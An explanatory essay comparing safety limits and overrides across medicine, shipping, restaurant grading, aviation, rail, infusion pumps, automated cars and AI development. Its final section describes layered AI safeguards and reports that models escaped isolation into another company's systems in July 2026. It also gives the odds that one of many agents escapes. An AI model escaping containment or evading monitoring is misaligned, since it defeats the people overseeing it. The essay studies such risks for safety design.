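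| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs a senior doctor, and a team with critical-care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The score can pick up a patient with no single alarming measurement. Suppose a patient is fully alert but takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a blood oxygen level of 94 per cent (1), an upper blood pressure of 108 (1), a pulse of 95 (1) and a temperature of 38.4°C (1). The total is 6, which calls for an urgent assessment. If the nurse gives oxygen and the oxygen level rises to 96 per cent, the patient loses the point for low oxygen but gains 2 for needing extra oxygen. The score rises to 7, so the better oxygen reading does not hide how ill the patient is.

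A trigger helps patients only if somebody responds to it. The largest trial of this kind of system, the MERIT study (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), used simpler triggers than NEWS2. Twelve of its 23 Australian hospitals, chosen at random, introduced an emergency team that staff could call when a patient met set criteria. Staff at those hospitals made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care and unexpected deaths was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

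In the trial, staff called the team for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what the teams could achieve if staff always called them, and it can't show how well NEWS2 works. But it suggests that hospitals could help more patients by getting staff to respond more often than by improving the alarm. If an alarm detects 90 per cent of deteriorations and staff respond to 30 per cent of those, 27 per cent of the patients get help. A perfect alarm would raise this to only 30 per cent, while doubling the response rate would raise it to 54 per cent.

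### Telling clinicians where an AI tool stops being reliable

An aircraft's automatic landing system has certified limits, including one for crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. If the crosswind limit is 25 knots and the control tower reports 28, the crew knows before the approach that it must land another way. Ong and colleagues contrast this with generative AI, which can give a false answer as confidently as a true one. A language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect valid reasoning either, so a doctor can't rely on it to reveal a mistake. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can build such systems to stay within clear limits and communicate their uncertainty.

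Limits are difficult to state even for a tool with one narrow task. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives the example of software that estimates the likelihood of cancer from mammograms. If developers train it on patients in Britain's National Health Service and a US hospital then uses it, its performance may drop quickly, even though the images look like the ones it was designed for. The software also works alongside people and other equipment, which tests on images alone leave out.

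For a tool like this, a developer could at least tell clinicians which patients and scanners it was tested on, how often it was wrong, when not to use it and what to do instead. The software could check some of these conditions itself and reject an image from an untested scanner. A general-purpose chatbot is harder, because a doctor can ask it about anything and no instrument measures how far a question is from the ones its developer tested. Error rates for separate tasks would still be useful. Suppose a model is right about common drugs 98 per cent of the time and about rare ones 80 per cent of the time. If only one test question in twenty concerns a rare drug, its overall accuracy is 97 per cent, and a doctor asking about a rare drug who has seen only that figure won't know that the model is wrong about such drugs one time in five.

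Ong and colleagues want clinicians to have what they call operational understanding, such as knowing which factors raised a patient's risk score. They don't expect an ordinary clinician to understand the inside of a neural network. More explanation is not always better, because a detailed but misleading account can make people trust a wrong answer. They also borrow a rule from pilots, who must understand at all times what the automation is doing. Pilots who lose that understanding reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off, until they regain it. Similarly, a doctor who couldn't see why a tool recommended a treatment might stop using its recommendations but still use it to gather test results, then work without it if those looked wrong too.

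That fallback requires doctors who can still do the work unaided. Ong and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for growths in the bowel. Their detection rate without AI was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. An observational study can't rule out other causes, but Ong and colleagues think hospitals should consider a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced breaks from using it. They also suggest tracking how often clinicians and the tool agree. Agreement may mean that both are right or that the clinicians have stopped checking, so the cases done without AI would serve as a baseline.

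They don't think medicine can copy aviation's rules wholesale. Patients aren't standardised the way aircraft are, and they make their own decisions, unlike passengers on a flight. Aviation has well-funded central bodies to oversee safety, while the equivalents in healthcare are often fragmented or short of money. Healthcare also takes place in many different settings, so a rule that suits an operating theatre may not suit a family doctor.

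The variation between patients matters most for showing where a limit is. An airliner's computer can place the amber band correctly because aircraft of the same type stall in much the same way. NEWS2 has to use a different oxygen scale for some patients with chronic lung disease, because their safe range is lower than other people's. Doctors could add that scale because they already knew which patients needed it, but when an AI tool is new, nobody may know yet which patients it fails.

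## Telling the public what the limit is and whether it is kept

People who face a risk they don't control need a way to find out what the limit is and whether the operator is keeping to it. Airline passengers never see the amber band on the pilots' screen. For about 150 years, though, merchant ships have had a mark on the hull that lets anyone on the quay check both.

### The load line

A merchant ship has a disc with a horizontal line through it midway along each side. If the water comes above the line, the ship is overloaded, and a passer-by can see this without an instrument or anyone's permission. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Plimsoll line* explains that the mark is used to check whether the ship has enough reserve buoyancy, the watertight volume above the waterline that helps keep it afloat. Modern ships have several lines because the safe depth varies with season, water density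 and region.

From 1835 the ship-inspection society Lloyd's Register had a voluntary rule that ships should keep three inches of hull above the water for every foot of depth in the hold, or five feet for a hold 20 feet deep. Many owners ignored it. According to Lloyd's List's *Plimsoll at 200* (2024), transatlantic ships often sat as deep in the water as canal boats, and one sailor's widow told an enquiry that she had stepped up from the deck into the rowing boat alongside.

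After a long campaign by the MP Samuel Plimsoll, the Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made the mark compulsory but let the owner decide where to put it. The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1890* reproduces the wording, under which the disc showed the greatest depth to which "the owner intends to load the ship". An owner could lawfully place it so high that the water would never reach it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What is the Plimsoll line* adds that some owners "apparently" painted it on the funnel, while Nautilus Federation's *Plimsoll draws the line* says a single defiant master did so. The Act required the disc to be on the ship's sides, so a line on the funnel would have been a protest rather than a legal mark.

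The owner's mark was not much use to the owner either. The Board of Trade, the government department responsible for shipping, often detained ships for overloading, sometimes when the water was no higher than the owner's own line. Lord Herschell described these disputes to the House of Lords in 1890 (recorded in Hansard). He said that in 1876 people had thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to fix a line on principles that would satisfy everyone. A committee under Sir Edward Reed later concluded that it could be done, and in 1885 it produced tables for calculating how much of a ship's side must stay above the water. The tables drew on the work of Benjamin Martell, the chief surveyor of Lloyd's Register, whose surveyors had reported how deeply ships were loaded in various ports.

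The Act of 1890 changed only a few words about the disc. The Board of Trade now had to approve the level of the disc's centre, in accordance with the committee's tables, and the disc showed the depth to which "it shall be lawful to load the ship". The Board could leave the approval to Lloyd's Register or to another society that the owner chose from those the Board accepted. The disc might look the same from the quay, but it now marked a legal limit instead of the depth to which the owner meant to load the ship. Making a limit visible does little good if the company it restricts can decide where the mark goes. Under the old Act, a ship could be dangerously overloaded with its mark in plain view above the water.

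Herschell supported the change with evidence that overloading had caused 30 of the 65 ship disappearances that investigators had examined, though he admitted that the proportion might not hold for all missing ships. A later study, *Loss of life at sea from shipping British coal since 1890*, found that deaths in the coal trade stayed high and reported that nobody had systematically monitored what happened after the change. The number of lives the fixed line saved is therefore unknown.

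The Earl of Ravensworth had told the Lords that clear side above the water did not guarantee a seaworthy ship, because so much depended on the cargo, how the crew stowed it and the strength of the hull. He also predicted that owners would load down to the line because the law entitled them to. He thought shipbuilders would design deep, narrow ships that had a plausible amount of clear side but would founder in heavy seas. The government's spokesman accepted that the line was no guarantee, but replied that an obviously overloaded ship was dangerous even if it was sound in every other way. The line also has to be enforced. Lloyd's List reports that European and Canadian authorities recorded 3,197 breaches of the load line rules in 2005.

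### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began giving every restaurant a card after its next inspection: an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything lower. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but now most restaurants had to display the result in the window. Economists could therefore study the effect of publishing inspection results separately from the effect of the inspections themselves.

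Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), collected every inspection score from 1996 to 1998 and the sales-tax records of thousands of restaurants. Inspectors visited at random times, so Jin and Leslie could compare the revenue of restaurants that had a hygiene grade card with that of restaurants still waiting for their first. Before the cards, revenue did not respond to changes in a restaurant's hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 per cent at those with a B and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent.

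Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Inspectors deducted 2 points for a dirty toilet, so one who overlooked it could turn an 88 into a 90 and a B into an A. To find out which explanation was right, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which in 1998 fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. Using other digestive illnesses as a further comparison, they estimated that the cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20 per cent.

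Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 places around the world that had since adopted restaurant grades, and found that people had cited the illness figure in 61 per cent of the debates they identified. They then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added official reports of illness. The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, including Los Angeles, a few years before the cards. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases there were already falling when the cards were introduced, while northern California had no such fall because it had no such outbreak.

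Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues also ran a *placebo test*, which applies a method to a case where the supposed cause is absent. They treated the other southern counties as if they had introduced cards in 1998, although none had changed its policy. Using Jin and Leslie's method, they estimated that admissions there fell by about a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles in the same data.

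Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted in their reply that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically distinguishable from the fall in the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began after 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit the county's 20,000 restaurants, but the supposed effect appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation.

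Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good reason to think that customers paid attention to the cards and that restaurants could earn more with an A. But the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that inspectors hadn't simply become more generous, and without those figures nobody can say how much cleaner the kitchens became. The same doubt applies to the Transparency Policy Project's finding that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by 2003.

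### What an outsider needs to know

Suppose that a factory takes cooling water from a river and tells its neighbours that it returns the water "at a safe temperature". No neighbour could ever catch it breaking that promise. To judge whether the factory has broken a limit, they would need six pieces of information:

- the quantity, such as the temperature of the water in the outflow pipe
- the value it must not exceed, such as 25°C
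- the method of measurement, such as an hourly average from a sensor at the end of the pipe
- the latest reading, such as 23.8°C last week
- the promised action, such as cutting production within an hour if the average passes 25
- a dated record of changes, such as a note that the limit was 24 until 1 March, and why the factory raised it

People tend to leave out the method and the record of changes, since a statement looks complete without them. Los Angeles inspectors changed their scoring rules in July 1997, before the cards, and Jin and Leslie estimated that this alone raised the average score by 8 points. A customer comparing a June score with an August one would have thought the kitchen had improved. The record of changes matters just as much. If the factory raises its limit from 24°C to 25°C and its water reaches 24.5°C the next day, anybody who doesn't know about the change will see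 nothing wrong.

Shipowners also had to give customs officers a written statement of the distance between the load-line disc and the ship's deck lines, and the master copied it into the crew's agreement and the log book. A sailor could then measure the distance and compare it with the record to check whether anyone had moved the disc.

*Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) distinguishes two questions about whether a system is "acceptably safe": whether it meets a standard, and whether the standard is strict enough. The paper's example is a lift whose steel cables are a hundred times stronger than its heaviest load requires. A critic may accept that measurement and still think the cables should be a thousand times stronger. An outsider can make this criticism only if the company publishes both the standard and the result. Kaas and Habli judge safety claims by the philosopher Paul Grice's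 rules for good conversation, which require them to be relevant, well founded, clear and detailed enough. A large amount of technical material can fail this test by making the argument hard to follow.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Frontier AI developers split this information between their safety frameworks and their *system cards*. A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. A reader needs both documents to work out how close the model is to a threshold.

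Frameworks usually name the quantity they limit, at least in outline, but they are less clear about the value of the limit. Google gives a number, a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs. Anthropic wrote of "certain parts" of acquiring a biological weapon, which didn't let anyone outside the company tell how far Claude Opus 4 was from crossing a limit.

The test method and the result are even harder to check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. This information rarely shows the exact test conditions, whether the result holds more generally, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If a model has a 45 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, allowing three attempts at each task would raise its score to 83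 per cent. A reader who knows the threshold but not the number of attempts can't tell whether the model has crossed it.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. If a developer uses a model internally for months and publishes the system card only at release, the public sees the test results after much of the danger has begun.

Campos and colleagues set out what a framework would have to state about the promised action. It needs a *key risk indicator*, a measurement that stands in for the danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, which depends on how much risk the developer is prepared to tolerate.

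For example, suppose a developer will tolerate one successful attack aided by its model every 100 years. Its analysts estimate that a model at the capability threshold would lead to one every five years without safeguards. The safeguards must therefore stop 95 per cent of these attacks. If they stop only 90 per cent, there will be one every 50 years, twice the rate the developer will tolerate. If a framework leaves out the tolerated risk, readers can't work out whether the safeguards are strong enough. In February 2025 Campos and colleagues wrote that no AI developer explicitly stated such a figure. They also cited 2024 reviews that found hardly any quantitative risk assessment in the frameworks of the time.

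Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an outside assessment deserves. At the lower levels, assessors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers; levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels measure how reliable the assessment is, so a level 4 assessment could still find a developer dangerously careless. Some of the authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR, and might carry out the assessments they recommend, though their description of present practice is unflattering to assessors too.

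Much like shipowners between 1876 and 1890, AI developers choose their own threshold. They also run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. A law that makes them publish a framework will achieve little if they can word it so vaguely that no test result could contradict it.

### Developers' reasons for publishing less

Security is the strongest reason for keeping some information secret. A developer would help the people it wants to stop if it published the questions it uses to test for knowledge of biological weapons, along with the model's best answers, or a list of tricks that get past its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential, and want independent experts to read them and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. Security is a much weaker reason for withholding the date of a test, the action a company promised to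 take, or the fact that it raised a threshold last month, because an attacker gains very little from knowing these things.

Commercial secrecy is a fair reason for a company not to reveal how it trains its models, but a weaker reason to hide the results, since a restaurant can post its grade without publishing its recipes. OpenAI and Microsoft have both published log-perplexity scores, but OpenAI was promoting its own proposal and chose what to release, so this doesn't prove that every result is harmless to publish. A reading from a half-trained model could show competitors what a company will be selling in six months. The developer could give that reading to an independent assessor immediately and to the public when the model is released.

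AI also changes quickly, so an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues sensibly conclude that each finding should come with the conditions under which it is valid, and should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Vague statements need less updating only because they contain little information.

Developers have a better argument when they say that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Parliament accepted a similar argument about ships in 1876, and left the line to the owners. Reed's committee did not wait for perfect knowledge. It offered tables that it thought would serve "for some years to come", and the 1890 Act allowed the Board of Trade to modify them. An AI developer could publish a provisional limit in the same spirit:

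> Our limit is a score of 60 per cent on our 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The current model scored 45 per cent on 2 March. We will not release a model that scores above 60 per cent until an outside team has spent 500 hours trying to get past its safeguards and failed. We raised the limit from 50 per cent on 1 February, and give our reasons below.

These figures are invented, but publishing real ones in this form would not reveal any test questions or training methods. The company would still have chosen the 60 per cent figure itself, but outsiders could at least dispute it and would know when it changed.

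## Automatic stops, warnings and overrides

Publishing a limit lets people know where it is, but designers must still decide whether to make it hard or soft, and whether a soft limit should resist the operator or only warn them.

### Choosing between a stop and a warning

The choice between an automatic stop and a warning depends partly on how fast harm follows. A train at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a driver who takes that long to notice a red signal and react may already have reached the next train. When a patient's blood pressure is falling slowly, a nurse has time to check whether the reading is right.

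Whether an automatic response makes people safer also depends on how often its sensor is wrong. Suppose that a dangerous condition arises on one flight in 100,000, and the sensor that detects it gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000. Ten out of every eleven activations will then be false, just as most hospital alarms can be, because the danger is rarer than the false readings. If the response is harmless, such as stopping a factory saw, false activations only waste time. If it pushes an aircraft's nose down, it may endanger ten flights for each one it helps.

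Finally, people sometimes have a good reason to cross a limit. A patient who has taken strong painkillers for years may need a dose that would kill somebody else, so a pump that blocked that dose would do harm. Nobody has a comparable reason to put a hand under a moving saw blade. Where good reasons exist but are rare, a designer can prevent the operator from crossing the limit alone but let a supervisor lift it.

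### Envelope protection in airliners

Airbus and Boeing chose different ways to keep pilots within safe flight limits. On Airbus airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's stick movements before moving the control surfaces. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets close to the most lift the wings can produce, and the computers prevent a stall. They also limit the bank angle to 67 degrees and the load on the structure to 2.5 g, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight. The Boeing 777 and 787 also have computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but near a stall or a steep bank, the computers make the controls harder to move. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can still go past the limit.

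Boeing's approach leaves the pilot free to damage the aircraft to save it. Suppose an airliner is diving towards high ground at 20 degrees, and its speed stays at 130 metres a second as the pilot pulls out. It loses about 69 metres before levelling off if the pilot pulls 2.5 g, and about 52 metres at 3 g, so a pilot without a hard limit could gain 17 metres. The structure has to withstand one and a half times its limit load, so 3 g might bend something but should not break it.

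On the other hand, a pilot afraid of overloading the wings might stop at 2 g and lose 104 metres. With the Airbus system, the same pilot can pull the stick back at once without having to judge where the limit is, and saves 35 metres. The better design therefore depends on whether pilots in an emergency more often pull too little or need more than the limit allows.

A hard limit also makes the aircraft depend on its sensors. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze in the same position on a Lufthansa A321, and the computers rejected the third, which was working. The computers then lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. The pilots had to hold the stick back to stop the descent, and later disabled the protection by switching off some of the computers that supplied it with data. When Airbus computers detect unreliable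 data, they automatically drop some of the protections, so the pilots lose the hard limit at the same time as their instruments become less trustworthy.

### How MCAS acted on one faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it. Boeing found that in some conditions the engines tended to raise the nose further when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Too high an angle causes a stall. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve handling. MCAS lowered the nose by turning the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

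Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators at America's National Transportation Safety Board set out what had happened on both flights:

1. The left angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading. It was about 20 degrees above the right sensor on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees above it on the Ethiopian one.
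2. The pilots retracted the flaps while flying by hand, which were the conditions in which MCAS could act. A high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.
3. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine or ten seconds.
4. The pilots moved it back, wholly or partly, with switches on the control wheel.
5. Five seconds after they released the switches, the reading was still high, so MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

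On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but the last few only partly. The effect can build up even when a crew responds every time. If each activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units and the pilots took back 2, the stabiliser would be a whole activation out of position after five rounds. Boeing had limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation, but had set no limit on the total.

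Pilots could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault. The captain used the switches to turn the motor off, but the problem returned when the captain turned it back on. The captain switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches too, and the flight recorder data suggest they used them. But the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before the crash, which means the motor was probably on again. MCAS acted once more five seconds later.

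On paper, then, pilots could override MCAS at any moment. Boeing relied on this when it classified an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which reduced the safety requirements the system had to meet. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and act at once. Boeing had pilots test this in a simulator, but the test only moved the stabiliser and left out the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. In the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and the crews received alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

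The NTSB found that the crews of the three flights responded differently from one another, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. An override helps only if the operator can recognise what is wrong and find the right control in time. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS. The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations and criticised its guidance for allowing such assumptions about crew responses in certification without clear direction.

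The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it with the column alone. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so a single sensor fault now switches MCAS off, which is a good trade-off for a function that only improves handling.

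### Trains that pass a red signal

Trains are better suited to hard limits, because stopping one is usually safe. For decades, though, most British trains had only a warning system. A horn sounded in the cab before a signal that was not green, and the brakes came on if the driver did not press a button. A driver who pressed it could carry on at full speed. On busy lines drivers pressed the button many times an hour, so they could easily do it without taking in the signal. In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and collided with an express, killing 31 people.

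By the end of 2003 the railway had fitted the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) at signals protecting junctions and at other high-risk places. When a signal fitted with TPWS is red, a transmitter in the track beside it triggers the emergency brake of any train that passes. A pair of transmitters some way before the signal are used to check the train's speed. Equipment on board measures how long the train takes to travel from one to the other, and applies the brake if the time is too short. If the transmitters are 20 metres apart and the timer is set to one second, the brake comes on above 20 metres a second, or 72 km/h.

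The second pair is necessary because trains take so long to stop. Suppose a train brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared and could meet another train 180 metres beyond the signal. If the brake comes on at the signal, the train will stop in time at speeds up to about 75 km/h. At 108 km/h it needs 375 metres to stop, so the brake has to come on earlier. If a speed check 250 metres before the signal applies the brake, the train has 430 metres to stop.

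TPWS checks speed only at fixed points, so a driver can slow down for the check and then accelerate. Full automatic train protection calculates a safe speed continuously and brakes whenever the train exceeds it, but it costs much more to install. Both systems depend on the wheels gripping the rails. In October 2021 a train approaching Salisbury with its brakes already on slid past a red signal on slippery rails and hit another train.

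The number of red signals that trains pass each year is a poor measure of how well TPWS works, because one of its functions acts only after a train has passed the signal. Suppose trains pass 300 red signals a year both before and after the system is fitted, but the number of trains reaching a point where they could hit something falls from 30 to 3. The count of signals passed would not change, even though the danger had fallen by 90%.

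Drivers sometimes have to pass a red signal, for example when it is broken. They must get the signaller's permission, then press a button that briefly suspends the train stop. In March 2015, the crew of a steam-hauled charter train used a cruder override and isolated the train's protection equipment. This caused a near miss at Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire, where the train passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that an express had just left.

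### What bypassing does to the risk

Simple arithmetic shows how much such bypasses matter. An *interlock* is a device that blocks an action, or stops a machine, unless conditions are safe. Suppose a plant needs one to act once in ten years, and it fails one time in 100. The plant can then expect 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, or one in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that the staff bypass the interlock 5 per cent of the time, or about 18 days a year. It cannot act during that time, so its overall chance of failure is (0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.0595. The expected number of accidents rises to 0.00595 a year, or about one every 168 years, which is almost six times as many as before.

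A more reliable device would help less than reducing the time on bypass. An interlock that fails one time in 1,000 would cut accidents by 14 per cent, to 0.0051 a year, while halving the time on bypass would cut them by 42 per cent, to 0.0035 a year. In this example, bypassing contributes as much risk as device failure once the interlock is off for about 1 per cent of the time, or less than four days a year.

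The calculation also assumes that dangerous moments are no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. But staff often bypass an interlock during start-up or repairs, when the plant is least stable. If half of the dangerous moments fall within the 5 per cent of the time that the interlock is bypassed, the expected rate rises to about 0.05 accidents a year, or one every 20 years.

A reliable interlock can also change what people do. If operators start using it as the normal way to stop the machine, they may need it once in two years instead of once in ten, which would raise the risk fivefold even though the device is just as reliable. Rasmussen expected this adaptation. A manager judging an interlock therefore needs to know how reliable it is, how often it acts and how many hours it is bypassed.

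Staff often bypass interlocks because of frequent false stops. If an interlock stops production every week and 50 out of 51 stops are false, the staff will look for a way to disable it. Repairing the sensor may then do more for safety than punishing staff for the bypass.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many hospital pumps contain a *drug library*, a list of drugs with limits the hospital has chosen for each. If a nurse enters a rate outside a soft limit, the nurse has to confirm it before continuing. If the rate is outside a hard limit, the nurse has to change it.

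Suppose the usual rate for a drug is 2 to 10 units an hour, and the hospital sets a soft limit at 10 and a hard limit at 20. If a nurse means to enter 5.0 but misses the decimal point, the pump registers 50 and the hard limit blocks it. If a patient needs 12 units an hour, the nurse can confirm that rate by pressing one more button. Errors between the two limits are harder to catch. A nurse who enters 15 instead of 5 sees the same request for confirmation as one who has a good reason to enter 12, and might confirm it out of habit.

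Hospitals can see from the pumps' records how often nurses override these alerts, but the rate is easy to misread. Suppose nurses on each of two wards receive 1,000 soft alerts in a year and override 900, a rate of 90 per cent. On the first ward, 890 of the overrides are doses that a doctor intended, so the limit is probably too tight. On the second, 200 are mistakes, so nurses have stopped reading the alerts. To distinguish the two cases, the hospital has to compare the overrides with the prescriptions.

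On the first ward, raising the soft limit from 10 to 12 might remove 700 alerts and make nurses more likely to read the other 300. The pump would then accept a mistaken 11 without an alert. That may be a good trade for a drug with a wide safe range but a bad one for a drug where a 10% overdose is dangerous.

The override rate also leaves out infusions that were never checked against a limit. Many pumps let a nurse enter a rate without choosing a drug from the library, which is useful for a new drug or in an emergency. If nurses do this for 20 per cent of infusions, and errors are equally common with and without the library, the library can catch at most 80 per cent of errors, however strict its limits are. If a hospital tightens its limits, more nurses could skip the library while the override rate stays the same. Dose limits also can't catch a correct dose given to the wrong patient.

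### Where automated cars may drive

An automated driving system works only in certain conditions, which engineers call its *operational design domain*. For example, a system might work only on motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, without snow, at up to 130 km/h. In most systems on sale, the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Manufacturers and safety bodies disagree about whether the car should also prevent the system from being used outside its domain.

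In May 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway while Autopilot was steering and controlling its speed. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A similar crash followed at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. Tesla argued that design conditions did not limit the use of a system of this kind, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

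That position has some merit. Maps contain mistakes and roads change, so a system that relied on maps would sometimes be unavailable on a suitable road. A driver can also see roadworks or fog that the car has not detected. If the system switched itself off without notice at the edge of its domain, the driver might not be ready to take over.

But the driver's judgement is a weak safeguard if the system works so well that watching the road becomes dull. A driver who looks away for five seconds at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres. A driver who has used the system on the wrong kind of road a hundred times without harm has also learned to expect none, as people do when they cross any limit safely.

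Treating entry to the domain differently from exit would resolve much of the dispute. A hard limit is reasonable on entry, because refusing to switch on automated driving causes the driver little trouble, even if the map is wrong. When the car is about to leave its domain while moving, it should warn the driver early and slow down if nobody responds.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention might be too weak to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to the system. The update mainly strengthened a soft limit on the driver, while the National Transportation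 Safety Board had asked for a hard limit on where the system could operate. In April 2024, after further crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

### Layers around an AI model

An AI developer faces the same choices, with the difference that the system behind the limit may look for a way round it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, sets out how it combines several safeguards as a model moves from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, lists four layers:

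- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend
- isolation, which restricts the files, tools and networks it can reach
- blocking safeguards, which check users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones
- monitoring, which looks for unusual behaviour so that people or machines can intervene

The balance between them changes at each stage, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next.

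| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, blocking safeguards and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI considers that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model has not finished its safety training. It therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside three nested barriers, and tests the barriers by having its strongest models try to get out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and security staff receive an alert.

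Internal deployment removes much of the isolation. An assistant needs access to the company's messages or source code to be much use to employees, but with that access its mistakes directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its models. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Employees who use its programming tool Codex must generally keep an automatic reviewer switched on, which refers risky actions back to them. This is a soft limit and, like the pump's request for confirmation, it depends on whether employees read what they approve.

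Public release gives people who want to misuse a model access to it. OpenAI has outside testers examine its most capable models before release. After release, it looks for patterns across accounts, since a series of requests may be suspicious even if each one looks harmless. It gives some of its strongest cyber and biological capabilities only to vetted users.

OpenAI stopped relying on isolation alone after July 2026, when its models got past their isolation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One reason isolation is not enough is that many agents may each have a chance to escape. OpenAI described a project in which 10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would. A barrier that is excellent against random faults can be poor against a large group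 of capable agents, particularly if they can share what they find.

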